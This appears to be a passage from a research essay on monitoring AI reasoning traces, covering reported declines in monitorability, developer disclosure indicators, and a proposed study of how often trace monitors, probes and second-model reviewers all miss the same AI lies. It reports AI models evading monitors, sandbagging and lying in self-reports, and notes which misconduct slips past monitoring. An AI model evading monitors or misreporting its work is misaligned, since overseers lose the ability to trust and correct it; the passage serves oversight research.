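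OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cautions that its findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. The caution is reasonable for the evasion results, but it applies less to the standard evaluations, where monitorability fell without that pressure.

The reasoning trace is still somewhat protected against evasion. When OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during coding work, a monitor that read everything always noticed, so Astra apparently cannot hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. Evasion may therefore mostly be limited to misconduct that needs little written reasoning, including many simple lies in a self-report.

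### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish with five indicators of monitorability.

| Indicator | Disclosure by each of the three developers |
|---|---|
| Access for qualified outsiders to raw traces and relevant details of the model's architecture | partial |
| How readable the traces are | partial |
| How well the traces reflect the model's actual reasoning | partial |
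| How much harmful behaviour escapes the monitoring system | partial |
| How much traces improve monitoring over actions alone | full |

Davies and Bearman infer that full disclosure is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. That is somewhat optimistic, since no developer has fully reported four of the five indicators. The developers also use different tests and definitions, so outsiders can't use their results to rank the models. Most of the figures come from private evaluations that nobody else can repeat.

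The disclosures suggest that the decline is not unique to OpenAI. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models but that its traces remain legible and informative. Anthropic reported a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to control its reasoning under the most effective prompt. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that publicity may not be enough to reverse the trend, because OpenAI released Astra after reporting its lower monitorability.

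None of the five indicators covers probes or measures whether two monitors miss the same behaviour. The last one comes closest, because it compares monitors that read actions, reasoning or both. But the miss rate of a monitor that reads both is not the same as the rate at which the other two both miss. The combined monitor might detect a contradiction between the reasoning and the actions that neither reveals alone, or miss something in the longer record that a narrower monitor would catch.

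### Counting joint misses

No published study appears to report how often a trace monitor, a probe and a second model all miss the same lies. The self-flagging experiment measured how many self-flagged attacks the monitor missed, which is one part of the overlap between self-reports and a second model. The other part is how many attacks the monitor caught that the agents did not flag.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) comes closest to measuring how independently probes and reasoning traces fail. It reports how often a probe and a trace monitor, GPT-4.1 Nano, gave the same verdict. It also reports each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of lies it catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

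| Model that produced the answers | Probe's F1 | Trace monitor's F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.8% | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4% | 68.5% | 93.8% |

The last two rows show almost the same agreement, but the trace monitor caught no lies in one and did fairly well in the other. Agreement is a poor guide to whether two detectors miss the same lies because it includes the honest answers that both pass. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are lies, each detector catches five, and neither raises a false alarm. If they catch the same five, they agree on every answer and both miss the other five. If they catch different ones, they still agree on 90 answers, but together they catch all 10 lies.

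To measure joint misses, researchers would need a set of statements that they know to be lies and a matching set of honest ones. They would have to establish that the model knew the truth. One method that Hollinsworth and colleagues use is to remove the pressure to lie and check that the model then gives the opposite answer. The researchers would then:

- run every channel on every statement, setting each to the same false alarm rate;
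- include reviewers from the model's own family and from another, with and without access to its trace;
- publish the number of lies that each combination of channels missed, separately for omissions, sandbagging, false claims of success and false claims about aims.

Comparing reviewers who see the trace with reviewers who don't would help separate joint misses caused by shared evidence from those caused by shared errors of judgement. The study would not need to be very large. With 400 lies, two channels that each miss 20% would jointly miss about 16 if their misses were independent and 48 if the correlation were 0.5, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

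The researchers should also repeat the count after telling the model about one of the channels, chosen at random. A model that keeps telltale words out of its trace might still trigger a probe, or it might switch to omissions that the probe also misses. In the second case, channels that missed different lies before the model was told would start to miss the same ones.
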